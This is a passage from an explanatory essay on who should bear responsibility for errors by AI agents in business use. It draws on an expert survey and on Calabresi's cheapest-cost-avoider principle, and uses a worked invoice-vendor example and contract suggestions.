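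The written comments show more disagreement than the medians do. On overreliance, one expert accepted that developers have primary responsibility "in some sense" but expected deployers, the firms that buy their models, to ignore even effective remedies. The expert wrote that deployers have "reasons and incentives not to" use these remedies and are responsible if they don't. The expert did not name the reasons, but an obvious one is that the remedies would slow work down.

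Experts on "loss of human agency and autonomy", the category closest to deskilling, disagreed about how responsible users are. One held users primarily responsible, so that practical remedies depend on their AI literacy and critical thinking. Another raised developers' responsibility rating to the maximum because their design choices come before anything deployers or users do.

Such disagreements are hard to settle with more data, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, because they concern what people owe one another. The experts also gave a single rating that covered three kinds of responsibility. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines these as obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). A high rating for developers could therefore mean that they can fix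 a problem, that they caused it, or that they ought to fix it.

The panel may also have leaned towards blaming developers. Only nine members said they worked at a frontier AI company, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which is more likely to buy AI models than to sell them, funded the study and reviewed its design, though it had no influence on the analysis. The ratings are good evidence that specialists do not regard users as the main safeguard, but weaker evidence about how to divide the work between a vendor and its customer.

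### Who could prevent the error most cheaply?

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If the boundary between technical and governance controls followed this rule, deployers and users would be assigned only the tasks they can do at lower cost than the developer. If the boundary mainly spares the developer work, they would also be assigned tasks the developer could do for less.

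Suppose the invoice vendor has 300 customers, and each spends £4,000 a year on clerks' time looking for duplicate payments. Software that made the search unnecessary would cost the vendor £60,000 a year. The vendor can do the job more cheaply if

cost of the fix < number of customers × cost that each customer avoids.

The vendor's cost of £60,000 is far less than the £1.2 million that 300 customers would spend at £4,000 each. But no single customer would pay £60,000 to save £4,000, so giving the job to its clerks looks sensible to each firm. If the vendor charged each customer an extra £200, it would cover its cost, and each customer would still save £3,800.

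Vendors may have little reason to prevent an AI agent's mistakes, because customers rarely know how many wrong payments each product leads to and can't easily tell which one is worth the extra money. The time clerks spend on these errors is already part of the wage bill, so customers may not see it as a cost of the agent. Some of the harm also falls on people outside the contract, such as a job applicant whom a company rejects because of an AI's mistake.

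Negotiation between the two companies can make this worse. Norhashim (2026), in *Responsibility for AI*, reports from a roundtable in Singapore that developers may try to limit their liability while deployers try to minimise their own responsibility. If both succeed, the duty falls to the employee who approves the output, who had no part in the contract. The number of companies adds to the confusion. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition, distinguishes companies that provide agent platforms from those that develop applications. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may end up holding it, although several layers of protection can also catch what one misses.

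Under Calabresi's test, responsibility falls differently in the three cases. The employer is mostly responsible for deskilling because it controls working hours. The developer bears more of the responsibility for oversight fatigue, since Anthropic's automated check stopped many more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Responsibility for overreliance is split more evenly, because the vendor controls the screen while the firm controls bonuses and knows the local facts.

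Standard terms of use do not reflect these differences and tell users to check the output even when software could have caught the error with less effort. This fits the suspicion that the boundary spares developers, but does not prove it. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, so a broad instruction to check may be the only one that suits them all. That excuse is weaker for a vendor that sells a product for one task, since it knows what its customers use the product for. The maker of a medical device has to consider a safer design before relying on warnings or training, and the invoice vendor could reasonably do the same.

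Firms that use AI, like developers, can avoid the burdens of safety. If a firm turns off a vendor's useful safeguard to save time, it could have prevented the resulting error by leaving the safeguard on. Competition also discourages developers who want to do more. MIT argues that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself while everyone shares the benefit, and concludes that voluntary action will not be enough without rules and enforcement.

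Until such rules apply, the invoice firm can deal with some of this in its contract. It could ask the vendor to guarantee that the agent checks for orders already paid, and to hand over the logs after a wrong payment. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get either. But the firm can promise its clerks, without anyone's agreement, that it will not discipline them for approving an error they could not have seen on the screen.
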